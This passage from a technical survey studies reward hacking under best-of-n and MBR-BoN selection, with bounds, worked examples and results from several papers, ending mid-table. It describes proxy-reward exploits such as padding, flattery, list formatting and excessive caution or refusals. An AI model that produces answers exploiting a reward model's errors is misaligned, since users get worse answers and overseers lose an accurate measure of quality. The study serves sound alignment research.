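| B | 0.50 | **1.60** | 0.45 | −0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.85 | **1.20** | −0.75 | 0.40 |
| D | 0.00 | **0.60** | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| E | −1.00 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.75 | **2.40** |

The rule returns B with probability 3/5, and C and the exploit E with probability 1/5 each. The exploit appears exactly as often as it would without selection.

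A different β would not help. E has the highest reward, so moving its probability elsewhere would lower the reward and also incur a penalty. In any pool, the stochastic Wasserstein rule returns the highest-scoring answer at least as often as plain sampling does. A smaller β can only give E more probability. Below 1.6, E also receives D's share, and below 1, it receives all the probability. Above 3, no probability moves and the rule is plain sampling, whereas MBR-BoN approaches MBR decoding as β grows. This may be why Ichihara and colleagues found that the stochastic Wasserstein rule got worse at high β.

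The rule is designed for robustness but keeps the exploit, E, because the theorem's limits are symmetric and allow E to be underrated by as much as it is overrated. At β = 2.5, the worst case for always returning B is that B's reward of 1.6 is accurate, E is really worth 4.4, and the other answers are also better than they seem. The pool would then average 2.19, so B would be 0.59 worse than plain sampling. The mixture of B, C and E avoids this risk and guarantees an improvement of 0.04. The whole reason for using MBR-BoN is the suspicion that unusual answers with high scores are usually exploits, but the theorem does not include that assumption.

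The guarantee also holds only when the errors are within the theorem's limits. Suppose B's reward is accurate but E's true reward is 0. Their errors then differ by 2.4, but at β = 2.5 the theorem allows a difference of at most 2.5 × 0.8 = 2. The guarantee covers this exploit only if β is at least 3, and the best guaranteed improvement is then zero.

### When MBR-BoN keeps exploits out

The break-even formula gives a simple guarantee for MBR-BoN itself. Suppose that for every exploit in the pool there is an ordinary answer whose reward is at most *L* lower and whose MBR score is at least *g* higher, with *g* above zero. Then MBR-BoN does not return an exploit for any β greater than *L*/*g*. This guarantee needs no assumption about transport costs or adversaries, but either condition can fail, and even when both hold, the rule may discard something valuable.

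There may be no suitable *L*. As the previous section explained, the similarity term can make up a reward difference of at most 2β, so an exploit that is overrated enough wins at any fixed β. Larger pools make such an exploit more likely. If reward errors follow a normal distribution, the largest error is about 1.8 standard deviations above the average in a pool of 16 and about 3.2 in a pool of 1,000. With heavier-tailed errors, the largest error grows faster. Each MBR score settles towards a fixed average as the pool grows, so MBR scores do not spread out in the same way. A β that works for 16 answers may therefore be too small for 1,000. If the reward model can only give scores within a fixed range, *L* cannot exceed the width of that range, so a large enough β exists, although it may leave the reward with little influence.

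The similarity difference *g* can also be negative, when the exploit is common. Suppose that three of five answers are near-copies of one exploit, with a similarity of 0.9 to each other. The other two are ordinary answers with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the exploit. The MBR scores are

$$M(\text{exploit}) = \frac{1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2}{5} = 0.64, \qquad M(\text{ordinary}) = \frac{1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2}{5} = 0.48.$$

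Each unit of β now gives the exploit another 0.16 points over the ordinary answers. Regularization can cause a failure that best-of-n would have avoided. If the reward model correctly scored an ordinary answer one point above the bad ones, best-of-n would return that answer, but MBR-BoN with β above 1/0.16 = 6.25 would return a bad one.

An exploit need not even be in the majority. In a large pool with the same similarities, let *p* be the exploit's share. The exploit becomes more typical than the ordinary answers when

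$$0.9p + 0.2(1 - p) > 0.8(1 - p) + 0.2p,$$

which is the case for *p* above 46%. If the ordinary answers were more varied, with a similarity of 0.5 to each other, 30% would be enough. Repetitive exploits thus have an advantage over good answers that take many different forms. This could matter for a reference model that developers have already trained to maximize the same reward model, since such training might have made its exploits frequent.

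A β high enough to reject E would also reject a rare excellent answer with the same reward and similarities. Whether to reject high-scoring outliers therefore depends on how often they are excellent, how much harm an exploit does and how much an excellent answer helps. If, compared with returning B, an exploit does four times as much harm as an excellent answer does good, rejecting outliers is better on average as long as fewer than 80% of them are excellent. If exploits are only slightly worse than ordinary answers and excellent ones are much better, even a small proportion of excellent answers is a reason to keep the outliers.

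### Limiting how much selection amplifies an answer

The best-developed theory of reward hacking in best-of-n uses density ratios instead of similarities. An answer's density ratio is its probability after selection divided by its probability under the reference model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume that the proxy reward is accurate on average for the reference model's answers, with a root-mean-square error of ε. They compare the true reward of the selected answers with that of some better distribution π\*. The shortfall of best-of-n, up to a constant factor, is at most

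$$R_{\max} \cdot \frac{\mathcal{C} \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

provided *n* is large enough. *R*_max is the largest possible reward, and 𝒞 measures how much more probability π\* gives to its answers than the reference model does. The first term falls with *n*, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows, because a larger pool also contains more opportunities to select on errors. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall really does grow like √*n* ε, up to logarithmic factors.

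Even with the best *n*, the guaranteed shortfall of best-of-*n* shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule achieves ε. Ignoring constants, an error ε of 0.001 would allow a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-*n* and 0.001 for the best rule. Huang and colleagues reach the better rate by penalizing the chi-squared divergence, which is based on the square of the density ratio. Their rule gives each answer a density ratio of max(0, (*R* − λ)/β), where the threshold λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Above λ, the ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas under KL regularization it grows exponentially. For a fixed β, their guarantee does not deteriorate as *n* increases.

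Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared rule on mathematics and chemistry questions, using Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and pools of up to 8,192 answers. On GSM8K with the smallest of four reward models, best-of-n had 5.6% lower accuracy than a single sample, while the chi-squared rule had 0.9% higher accuracy. With the two largest reward models, best-of-n improved accuracy slightly more than the chi-squared rule did, by 12.1% against 12.0% and 13.1% against 12.4%. The comparison gives the chi-squared rule an advantage, because they chose its best β but did not tune *n* for best-of-n.

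Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n by changing the measure of success to the win rate, the probability that the selected answer beats a fresh sample from the reference model. They measure reward error as the share of answer pairs that the proxy ranks differently from the true reward, counting a mistaken or missed tie as half. Under these definitions, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The win rate is a reasonable standard for everyday quality, where human judgements usually come as comparisons. It is less suitable when an exploit could do serious harm, because a dangerous answer and a slightly disappointing one both count as a single loss.

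Too large an *n* still leads to reward hacking in their analysis. To prevent it, they propose drawing *n* answers and returning a random one from the top 1/*m* by proxy reward. Selection then makes an answer at most about *m* times as likely, however large the pool. If ε is now the share of misranked pairs, the shortfall in win rate is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\mathcal{E}_m(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + m\,\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}.$$

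The first term is the probability that π\* puts on answers in excess of *m* times their probability under the reference model. Only the last term depends on *n*, and it shrinks as *n* grows. Sriraman and Block also prove that the chi-squared rule can do worse than theirs by an arbitrarily large factor when the goal is the win rate.

The example from the first section, where half of the answers were correct and an overrated 1% made best-of-n fail in large pools, shows how the cap works. If we instead return a random answer from the top half, the chance that it is correct approaches 98% as the pool grows, because the overrated 1% can make up only 2% of the top half. With the top tenth, the chance approaches 90%, and with the top hundredth it approaches zero. But a model that was right only one time in ten would need the top tenth, since correct answers would make up at most a fifth of the top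 half. So *m* needs tuning, just as *n* does. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the dominant method where stability at large *n* is not required.

None of these bounds is tighter for MBR-BoN than for best-of-n. Both methods return one of *n* samples, so both can make an answer up to *n* times as likely, and the √*n* ε term applies to both. Choosing an answer close to the pool in embedding space does not lower the density ratio. MBR decoding in particular may make one central answer much more likely.

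Density-ratio rules limit how much more common an exploit becomes, but they do not eliminate it. The KL, chi-squared and top-fraction rules all favour higher rewards, so they never make the highest-scoring answer rarer than it was under the reference model. If an exploit appears once in 1,000 answers, choosing from the top tenth returns it about once in 100 prompts at most. MBR-BoN has no such limit, but it can exclude the exploit altogether when its conditions hold.

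The difficulty with rare good answers affects all of these rules. Sriraman and Block prove a lower bound for any rule that works from samples and proxy rewards. They fix the rule, find a small set of answers that it does not favour, and suppose that exactly those answers are better than their scores indicate. The bound also applies to rules that use embeddings, because the proof allows true quality to be unrelated to meaning. A similarity-based rule can do better only if the reward model's errors follow a pattern that similarity reveals.

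### A Wasserstein penalty during training

Na and colleagues use a Wasserstein penalty to train the language model itself, applying it to the choice of each token instead of to whole answers. In their example, a model describes a picture of a small cat. Switching from "cat" to "kitten" should count as a smaller change than switching from "cat" to "table", but a divergence based on probabilities alone may treat the two changes alike. A Wasserstein distance between token embeddings gives the switch to "kitten" a smaller penalty.

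Computing the exact transport distance at every step would be too slow, so the method adds a term that smooths the transport plan and allows a fast iterative solution. The two-function duality then turns the distance into a deduction from each token's reward. Truncating the vocabulary keeps the additional training time to 2.5% per step. Because the duality uses two functions, cosine distance causes no theoretical difficulty. On a summarization task, the model trained with cosine distance won 64% of comparisons against a KL-trained model, and the one trained with Euclidean distance won 61%.

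GPT-4 judged these comparisons on 50 randomly drawn prompts in each of five rounds, and the models had only 2 billion parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rate on the same task was 53%. The results suggest that taking meaning into account improves the penalty somewhat, at least for small models. They are weaker evidence about MBR-BoN, because training adjusts a whole distribution, as the stochastic rule does, rather than picking the most typical answer from a pool. The comparisons also did not measure whether the Wasserstein penalty prevented any particular exploit.

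## Which answers lie far from the rest: exploits, rare good answers and variety

MBR-BoN can block an exploit only if some acceptable answer in the same pool is more typical. The best evidence that exploits are outliers comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning and depends on a special way of representing answers. Some features that reward models overrate, such as length, are common in ordinary samples. Favouring typical answers can also do harm when the reward model is accurate, because it can replace a clear answer with a compromise or discard a correct answer that few samples contain.

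### What the MBR score measures

Jinnai and colleagues sampled 128 answers from Mistral 7B for each of 1,000 AlpacaFarm prompts and embedded each answer. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the embeddings vary most, and measured how far each answer lay from the centre of its pool along the first few directions. The table shows how this distance correlated with the MBR score and with the logarithm of the answer's probability, averaged over the prompts.

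| Number of directions | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with MBR score | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.85 |
| Correlation with log-probability | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Answers near the centre thus had high MBR scores. The correlations were almost the same for prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They were weaker for translation (−0.39 to −0.67), where the utility function was COMET, which also uses the source text.

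An answer's probability told Jinnai and colleagues almost nothing about its position. This fits the earlier finding that probability mostly reflects length.

The strong correlations in the first row are less informative than they look, because they follow almost entirely from the definitions. If every embedding *e*ᵢ has length 1 and ē is the pool's mean embedding, an answer's squared distance from the centre is

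$$\|e_i - \bar{e}\|^2 = 1 + \|\bar{e}\|^2 - 2\, e_i \cdot \bar{e} = 1 + \|\bar{e}\|^2 - 2M(y_i).$$

The first two terms are the same for every answer in the pool, so the squared distance and the MBR score have a correlation of exactly −1. Jinnai and colleagues measured weaker correlations because they used only a few directions and a slightly different measure of distance. Their result confirms that the MBR score measures centrality and that a few directions capture most of the variation between answers. It does not show where exploits lie, since the calculation used neither rewards nor quality.

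To test the premise, one would have to take the high-scoring answers in ordinary pools, separate the exploits from the good answers, and compare the two groups' MBR scores. Suppose 30% of the high-scoring answers are exploits. If the exploits are as typical as the good answers, a similarity term will remove both at the same rate, and 30% of the remaining high-scoring answers will still be exploits.

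### Hacked answers in a reward model's latent space

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to such a test. A standard reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from it. InfoRM first compresses that list into a much shorter one, with 128 numbers in the best-performing version. Its training favours keeping information that predicts human preferences and penalizes keeping anything else. Researchers call the short list a latent representation, and the space of all such lists the latent space.

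The team used reinforcement learning to train Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, against a standard reward model. They plotted its answers from before and after training in a two-dimensional projection of InfoRM's latent space. GPT-4 marked an answer as hacked if it was excessively cautious, missed what the user wanted, or contained a lot of repetitive and meaningless text. Most of the hacked answers lay well away from the original model's answers, and this pattern held on 16 sets of prompts. On helpfulness prompts, an index of how far the new answers had moved jumped between training steps 600 and 700, as the outliers appeared.

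Flattened plots can distort distances, so a follow-up by Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measured distance in the latent space itself. It covered four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts. The measure was the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)},$$

where *s* is the answer's latent representation, μ is the mean for the original model's answers, and the matrix Σ describes how much those answers vary in each direction. The formula in effect divides each deviation by the normal variation in that direction. Suppose that ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. An answer 10 units from the mean in the first direction has a distance of 1 and is unremarkable. An answer only 5 units away in the second direction has a distance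 of 5 and is a clear outlier.

By this measure, hacked answers formed a separate group with much larger distances than the trained models' other answers. Miao and colleagues then added the distance as a penalty during training. On harmlessness prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, a Llama 2 model trained with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against one trained without it and lost 16.3%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, where InfoRM had already eliminated the visible hacking, it won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. The penalty therefore helped more where hacking remained. Against a model trained with a KL penalty on the same reward model, it won 57.0% and lost 13.0% on helpfulness prompts, but won 30.0% and lost 24.2% on harmlessness prompts.

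These results support penalizing outliers in general, but they are weak evidence for MBR-BoN. In one comparison, with Llama 2 on AlpacaFarm prompts, the team also tried cosine and Euclidean distance in the same latent space. Cosine distance was close to zero for both hacked and ordinary answers, and with Euclidean distance the two groups overlapped heavily. MBR-BoN applies cosine similarity to sentence embeddings, where the result might be different, but the failure shows that whether hacked answers stand out can depend on the distance measure.

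Whether hacked answers are outliers also depends on the space in which distance is measured. Miao and colleagues found that outliers in the latent space of a standard reward model were not reliably hacked answers. They attribute the clean separation in their compressed space to the compression, which removes variation unrelated to preferences. A sentence embedding keeps much of that variation because it represents what a text means, not whether people would like it. An unusual example in a good answer could therefore move that answer further from the rest than a paragraph of flattery would.

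The two methods also differ in what they compare an answer with. Miao and colleagues took the mean and variation from the original model's answers to many prompts, while an MBR score uses only answers to the same prompt. A developer could estimate Σ in advance and use the Mahalanobis distance instead of the MBR score. A single pool would be too small to estimate Σ from, at least with ordinary embeddings, because Σ has no inverse unless there are more answers than embedding dimensions.

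Perhaps the most important difference is where the answers come from. Over hundreds of steps, reinforcement learning can make a model produce text that the original model would practically never have written. Best-of-n chooses among the original model's own samples, so its exploits are likely to be less extreme. GPT-4's instructions also described obvious failures, so an answer that gained its reward through a confident tone or slightly flattering wording would probably have counted as normal. Any such answers near the centre would not have weakened the pattern.

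### Exploits that are common in ordinary samples

Extra length is the best-documented feature that reward models overrate and ordinary samples often have. In AlpacaFarm, best-of-16 returned answers about twice as long as the average sample, so pools of 16 must regularly have contained answers that long. Both InfoRM papers found that models trained against a standard reward model wrote considerably longer answers than models trained against InfoRM. GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM models' answers overall, which suggests that much of the extra length did not improve quality.

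Whether a similarity term counteracts this depends on the utility function. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two answers each contain 60 distinct words and share 50, their similarity is 50/70, or about 0.71. If one of them grows to 120 distinct words while still sharing 50, the similarity drops to 50/130, or about 0.38. Padding with new words therefore lowers Jaccard similarity, but cosine similarity between embeddings has no such built-in penalty. An answer that gives the usual advice at twice the length may have nearly the same embedding as the others.

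Formatting and flattery pose the same problem. Suppose a reward model overrates bulleted lists by one point and 40% of a model's answers are lists. A pool of 16 answers has only about one chance in 3,500 of containing no list, so best-of-n will almost always have an overrated answer available. Lists are too common in the pool to be outliers, so the similarity term can do little about the bias. The fix has to come from the reward model or from a correction aimed specifically at lists.

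Excessive caution, one of the faults GPT-4 looked for, could be even harder to avoid. Refusals tend to be short and alike, so if the reference model refuses fairly often, they raise one another's MBR scores, just as duplicated exploits do (see the previous section).

Ordinary mistakes fit the premise better than exploits do. Choi and Li (2026) propose *ModeX*, which picks a typical answer without a reward model, and assume that good answers form coherent groups while errors are scattered. If so, good answers can get the highest MBR scores without being a majority. Suppose that 4 answers in a pool of 16 are correct and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and that all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. Each correct answer has an MBR score of (1 + 3 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.2)/16 = 0.36, against (1 + 15 × 0.2)/16 = 0.25 for each wrong one. There is less reason to expect exploits to be scattered,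 because a reward model's bias favours the same feature every time, whereas a mistake in arithmetic can lead to many different results. Choi and Li also warn that their method can reinforce an error that most samples share.

### When the most typical answer is a compromise

The most central answer may not belong to any of the main groups in the pool. Suppose someone asks a yes-or-no question, and the reference model produces three answers that say yes, three that say no, and one that hedges. Answers on the same side have a similarity of 0.8, answers on opposite sides 0.2, and the hedge has a similarity of 0.6 to everything else. The MBR scores are

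$$M(\text{yes}) = M(\text{no}) = \frac{1 + 2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.2 + 0.6}{7} \approx 0.54, \qquad M(\text{hedge}) = \frac{1 + 6 \times 0.6}{7} \approx 0.66.$$

MBR decoding returns the hedge, although six of the seven answers take a clear position. Under MBR-BoN with β = 10, a clear answer would need a reward about 1.1 points higher than the hedge's to win. In a large pool with the same similarities and very few hedges, a hedge has the highest MBR score even if the sides are uneven, unless one side has more than two thirds of the answers.

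A hedge may be the best answer when the evidence is divided, but in other cases it is plainly wrong. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes one such case. A customer complains about a router that keeps losing its connection, and the prompt tells the model to respond with *either* a list of steps *or* an email requesting a replacement. The pool contained two lists of steps, three emails, and one answer that offered some steps followed by a line to send to the shop. MBR decoding chose the mixed answer, the only one that broke the instruction. Its utility function was BLEURT, a neural network that scores how well one text matches another.

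To see how often the rest of the pool distorts the choice, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 pools in which the type of each answer was known. They had a 13-billion-parameter language model write 25 answers of each type to the same prompt. In one set of pools, the types were a single sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table. A second set varied the emotion of the reply, and a third varied its purpose, such as asking a question or giving information. They then checked whether the answer that MBR decoding chose from the whole pool was also the one it would have chosen from answers of that type alone.

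This was true in 48.3% of pools with BLEURT and 36.3% with BERTScore, another neural measure of similarity. MBR decoding therefore did much better than picking at random from a group of 25, which would give 4%. But it often chose, for example, the list that most resembled a paragraph instead of the most typical list. Answers' rankings within a group were nearly unrelated to their rankings in the whole pool, with average correlations of 0.14 and 0.08. Real pools are probably less evenly divided, which would reduce the distortion.

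### Finding a group before choosing its centre

One solution is to find the largest group of similar answers first and pick the most typical answer within it. ModeX does this in three steps:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of answers, by adding up the Jaccard similarities for single words, pairs of words and triples of words.
2. Divide the pool into two halves so that the links between them are as weak as possible, keep the larger half, and repeat until the remaining answers are too closely connected to divide.
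3. Return the answer with the highest total similarity to the others that remain.

The last step is MBR decoding within the group. On the seven-answer pool above, the first division separates yes from no and puts the hedge on one of the two sides. That side is larger, with three clear answers and the hedge. Counting each answer's similarity to itself, a clear answer on that side has a total similarity of 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 0.6 = 3.2 and the hedge has 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, so ModeX returns a clear answer. Whether it says yes or no is arbitrary, as it should be when the pool is evenly split.

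With 16 samples from a Qwen model, ModeX raised accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics problems from 71.0% for a single sample to 78.0%. With a weaker Llama model, accuracy rose from 38.8% to 49.3%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 75.6%, and a faster variant that drops unpromising answers while the model is still writing them reached 78.7%. Choi and Li's main comparison doesn't include MBR decoding over the whole pool, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from finding a group and how much from simply picking a typical answer.

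Eikema and colleagues compared their remedies with standard MBR decoding. The simplest, the cut-off, sets every similarity below a threshold to a small constant or zero, so very different answers no longer count. A second method finds the largest cluster, using an embedding model trained to recognize the type of answer, and applies MBR decoding within it. A third multiplies each similarity by the cosine similarity of those embeddings. In the constructed pools, the share of choices that were best in their own group rose by 28 to 39 percentage points over standard MBR decoding with the second and third methods, and by 6 to 12 points with the cut-off.

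The threshold has to suit the similarities in the pool. In the seven-answer example, a threshold of 0.7 removes the hedge's similarities to all other answers, so the hedge's MBR score falls to 1/7, or 0.14, while a clear answer still scores 2.6/7, or 0.37. A threshold of 0.5 removes only the similarities between yes and no answers, which increases the hedge's lead from 0.11 to 0.20.

Eikema and colleagues also tested the methods on ordinary prompts, with 30 samples from the same language model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won, according to a judge model. The opponent was an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups.

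| | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Largest cluster | Weighted by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.1 |
| MT-Bench, first question | 76.3 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 78.8 |
| MT-Bench, with follow-up | 71.3 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.4 |

The differences are small, except for the cut-off's result on the first MT-Bench questions. That result was 11 more wins out of 80, from the method that had helped least in the constructed pools. The team also looked for larger improvements on prompts with more varied answers and found no clear trend. Compromise answers are a real problem, but they seem to have only a modest effect on everyday quality. All these tests used MBR decoding without a reward term. The cut-off would be easy to add to MBR-BoN, since it only changes the utility function.

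### Lost variety and lost rare answers

Choosing a clear answer from the largest group does not preserve the variety of the reference model. Suppose a model says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, with the same similarities as before and no hedges. MBR decoding returns an answer from whichever side is larger in the pool, so the share of users who get a yes rises from 60% with plain sampling to about 79% with pools of 16 and 99% with pools of 128. This loss appears only when people ask the same question repeatedly. It would matter to someone who wants several different story ideas, or to a developer who uses the answers as training data, but not to a person who asks once and gets a good answer.

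Best-of-n also reduces variety. If the reward model consistently scores a yes slightly higher, best-of-n will select a yes from large pools almost every time. Measuring how much variety the similarity term removes therefore requires comparing MBR-BoN with best-of-n instead of plain sampling. An experimenter could draw many separate pools for the same prompt, apply both rules to each pool, and measure how similar each rule's selected answers are to one another. The main experiments on MBR-BoN by Jinnai and colleagues return a single answer per prompt and score its quality, so they do not measure this loss of variety.

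The loss of a rare correct answer matters even to a person who asks only once. Choi and Li's mathematics results give some idea of how large this loss is, because they also tested best-of-16 with a reward model. Best-of-16 reached 82.0% with the Qwen model, 4 points more than ModeX, and 63.0% with the Llama model, almost 14 points more. Since a single Llama sample was correct only 39% of the time, correct answers were probably a minority in many of its pools. Selection by reward could still find some of them, while a rule based on agreement alone could only pick from the largest group. MBR-BoN falls somewhere in between, depending on β.

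An application that can show several answers can include both typical and rare ones. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) extends MBR decoding to sets of answers in two ways. Diverse MBR balances quality against variety with an adjustable weight. *k*-medoids MBR divides the pool into *k* clusters and returns the central answer of each. It tries to maximize the total similarity between each sample and the returned answer nearest to it.

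In the seven-answer pool with *k* = 2, one yes and one no have a total similarity of 2.6 + 2.6 + 0.6 = 5.8, where the last term is the hedge's similarity to either of them. The hedge and one yes have only 1 + 2.6 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.4. The method therefore returns a yes and a no and leaves out the hedge, which would have won if the method had to return a single answer. On all the tasks in the paper, the best answer in the set was better with these methods than with the alternatives. That measure assumes that someone can recognize the best answer, so an application that must return one answer still needs a reward model or some other check to choose it.

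## Tests with a second reward model as the standard

Jinnai et al. and Ichihara et al. tested whether MBR-BoN improves answers to ordinary prompts, using a second, stronger "gold" reward model in place of human judges. MBR-BoN clearly beat best-of-n when the proxy reward was almost unrelated to the gold reward. With better proxies, the improvement was small or absent, and a simple rule that favours longer answers usually did about as well as MBR-BoN.

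### What a gold reward can show

In these experiments, the proxy helps select one answer from each pool, and the gold model then scores that answer. Every selection rule chooses from the same pools, so any difference in gold reward comes from the choice of answer.

A low gold reward is not enough to show reward hacking, because a useless proxy would produce one too. Khalaf and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the true reward once selection becomes strong enough, while the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the reference model keep rising. By this definition, best-of-n with random scores is not reward hacking, because it wastes samples but doesn't make the answers worse. To distinguish reward hacking from a useless proxy, an experimenter needs gold rewards for several pool sizes, or at least a comparison with plain sampling.

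*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three proxy reward models on 1,000 prompts, with pools of up to 405 answers. As the pools grew, proxy rewards rose for all three. The conventionally trained proxy gave its selected answers the highest scores, but those answers had the lowest gold rewards, which are the scores from the second reward model.

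That experiment trained both the gold model and the proxies on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) likewise trained its proxies on 80,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons and its gold model on the entire collection. If those comparisons tend to favour some superficial feature, both reward models can learn to overrate it, and responses that exploit the proxy's error will then get inflated gold rewards too.

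Suppose a proxy reward is the sum of three independent parts that follow the same bell curve: true quality, an error that the gold model shares, and an error that it does not share. If an answer scores 4.5 points above average, each part contributes 1.5 points on average. The gold reward will then put the answer about 3 points above average, which is twice its real advantage. The experiment would detect only the error that the gold model does not share.

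Shared errors can also distort a comparison between selection rules. If both reward models overrate long answers, a rule that returns longer answers will get a higher gold reward than one that avoids padding, even if its answers are no better.

### Jinnai and colleagues' results

Jinnai and colleagues published their main experiment in 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. The experiment's three prompt sets were AlpacaFarm's evaluation set of 805 instructions and the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of hh-rlhf, a collection of human preferences from the AI company Anthropic. Mistral 7B and Dolly, an older open model with 3 billion parameters, produced up to 128 answers to each prompt.

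Three reward models served as proxies. OASST comes from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. SHP-Large and SHP-XL are two sizes of a model that predicts which of two answers people will find more helpful. The gold model was Eurus-RM-7B (Eurus), which Ichihara and colleagues also used. They chose it because it is openly available and agrees well with human preferences on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

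In most settings, MBR-BoN had a higher gold reward than both best-of-n and MBR decoding. Its proxy reward was lower than that of best-of-n, as it would be for any other rule, because best-of-n always takes the highest proxy reward in the pool. Only the higher gold reward is therefore evidence in favour of MBR-BoN.

Jinnai and colleagues then varied the gold model. They used each of the three proxies to select answers and scored those answers with the other two and with PairRM, a reward model that compares answers in pairs. MBR-BoN beat best-of-n in every combination except those that paired SHP-Large with SHP-XL. These two models were trained on the same data, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.66. The rankings from SHP-Large had a correlation of only 0.29 with those from OASST and 0.20 with those from PairRM.

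Jinnai and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not a problem when the proxy and gold models agree closely. This holds for the measured gold reward, but using SHP-XL as the gold model cannot reveal errors it shares with the proxy, SHP-Large. The best-of-n answers chosen with SHP-Large scored highest under SHP-XL, but scored below MBR-BoN's answers under OASST or PairRM. The choice of gold model can therefore change which decoding rule wins, even with the same prompts, pools and proxy.

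The most direct evidence about reward hacking comes from the small Pythia proxies described in the first section. With these proxies, best-of-n lost gold reward in large pools. MBR-BoN's advantage over best-of-n was greatest in large pools and with the less accurate proxies, where reward hacking was worst. The two rules performed equally well with the proxy trained on 4,000 preferences.

That last proxy was still weak, and its rank correlation with the gold reward was hardly higher than that of the proxy trained on 2,000 preferences. Rank correlation is therefore only a rough guide to whether MBR-BoN will help.

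### Training on the selected answers

Developers also use best-of-n to produce training data. If that data contains exploits, a model trained on it may start to produce them regularly, and a similarity term is of little use against exploits that are common in the pool.

Jinnai and colleagues tested best-of-n and MBR-BoN as ways to choose training answers for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For each instruction, they sampled 128 answers from Mistral 7B. They used the answer selected by best-of-n or MBR-BoN as the better answer and the one with the lowest OASST score as the worse answer. The training data covered about 9,700 AlpacaFarm instructions and 5,000 from each of the two parts of hh-rlhf.

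Averaged over three training runs, the models trained on MBR-BoN's selections had higher Eurus scores than those trained on best-of-n's. Both did much better than models trained on pairs from pools of only two answers. Jinnai and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the trained models' answers to 300 prompts per set from 1 to 10, and its ratings were also higher overall for the MBR-BoN models. GPT-4o and Eurus agreed 71% of the time on AlpacaFarm and 75% on hh-rlhf, where guessing would give about 50%. This makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of Eurus, but GPT-4o rated the trained models' answers, not the answers that MBR-BoN itself returns.

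### Win rates against best-of-n

Ichihara and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original MBR-BoN experiments, published exact figures for a larger set of rules and proxies. They sampled 128 answers of up to 256 tokens from Mistral 7B for each of AlpacaFarm's 805 evaluation prompts and for 1,000 prompts from each part of hh-rlhf. They added two proxies to the earlier three: PairRM and RM-Mistral-7B, a stronger reward model. They tuned β for each rule on separate prompts.

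The table gives the percentage of prompts for which Eurus scored a rule's answer above the best-of-n answer, with ties counting as half. A value of 50 means the rule did as well as best-of-n. The second column is the rank correlation between proxy and gold rewards. "Length" is a rule that favours longer answers. The last two columns are the randomized rules from the section on mathematical guarantees.

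| Proxy | Rank corr. | Random sample | MBR | MBR-BoN | Length | KL | Stochastic Wasserstein | Stochastic KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaFarm** | | | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.39 | 20.5 | 36.0 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 50.1 | 12.6 |
| SHP-Large | 0.29 | 30.3 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 20.9 |
| SHP-XL | 0.35 | 29.4 | 40.8 | 49.0 | 50.2 | 26.2 | 49.5 | 18.7 |
| PairRM | 0.33 | 27.1 | 39.1 | 50.7 | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 28.0 |
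| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 49.9 | 50.8 | 48.6 | 50.1 | 4.7 |
| **Harmlessness** | | | | | | | | |
| OASST | 0.37 | 26.7 | 40.8 | 52.1 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 49.7 | 20.5 |
| SHP-Large | 0.09 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 42.3 |
| SHP-XL | 0.14 | 46.3 | 50.7 | 57.1 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 49.8 | 37.1 |
| PairRM | 0.36 | 28.0 | 42.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 30.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 7.1 | 14.8 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 5.5 |
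| **Helpfulness** | | | | | | | | |
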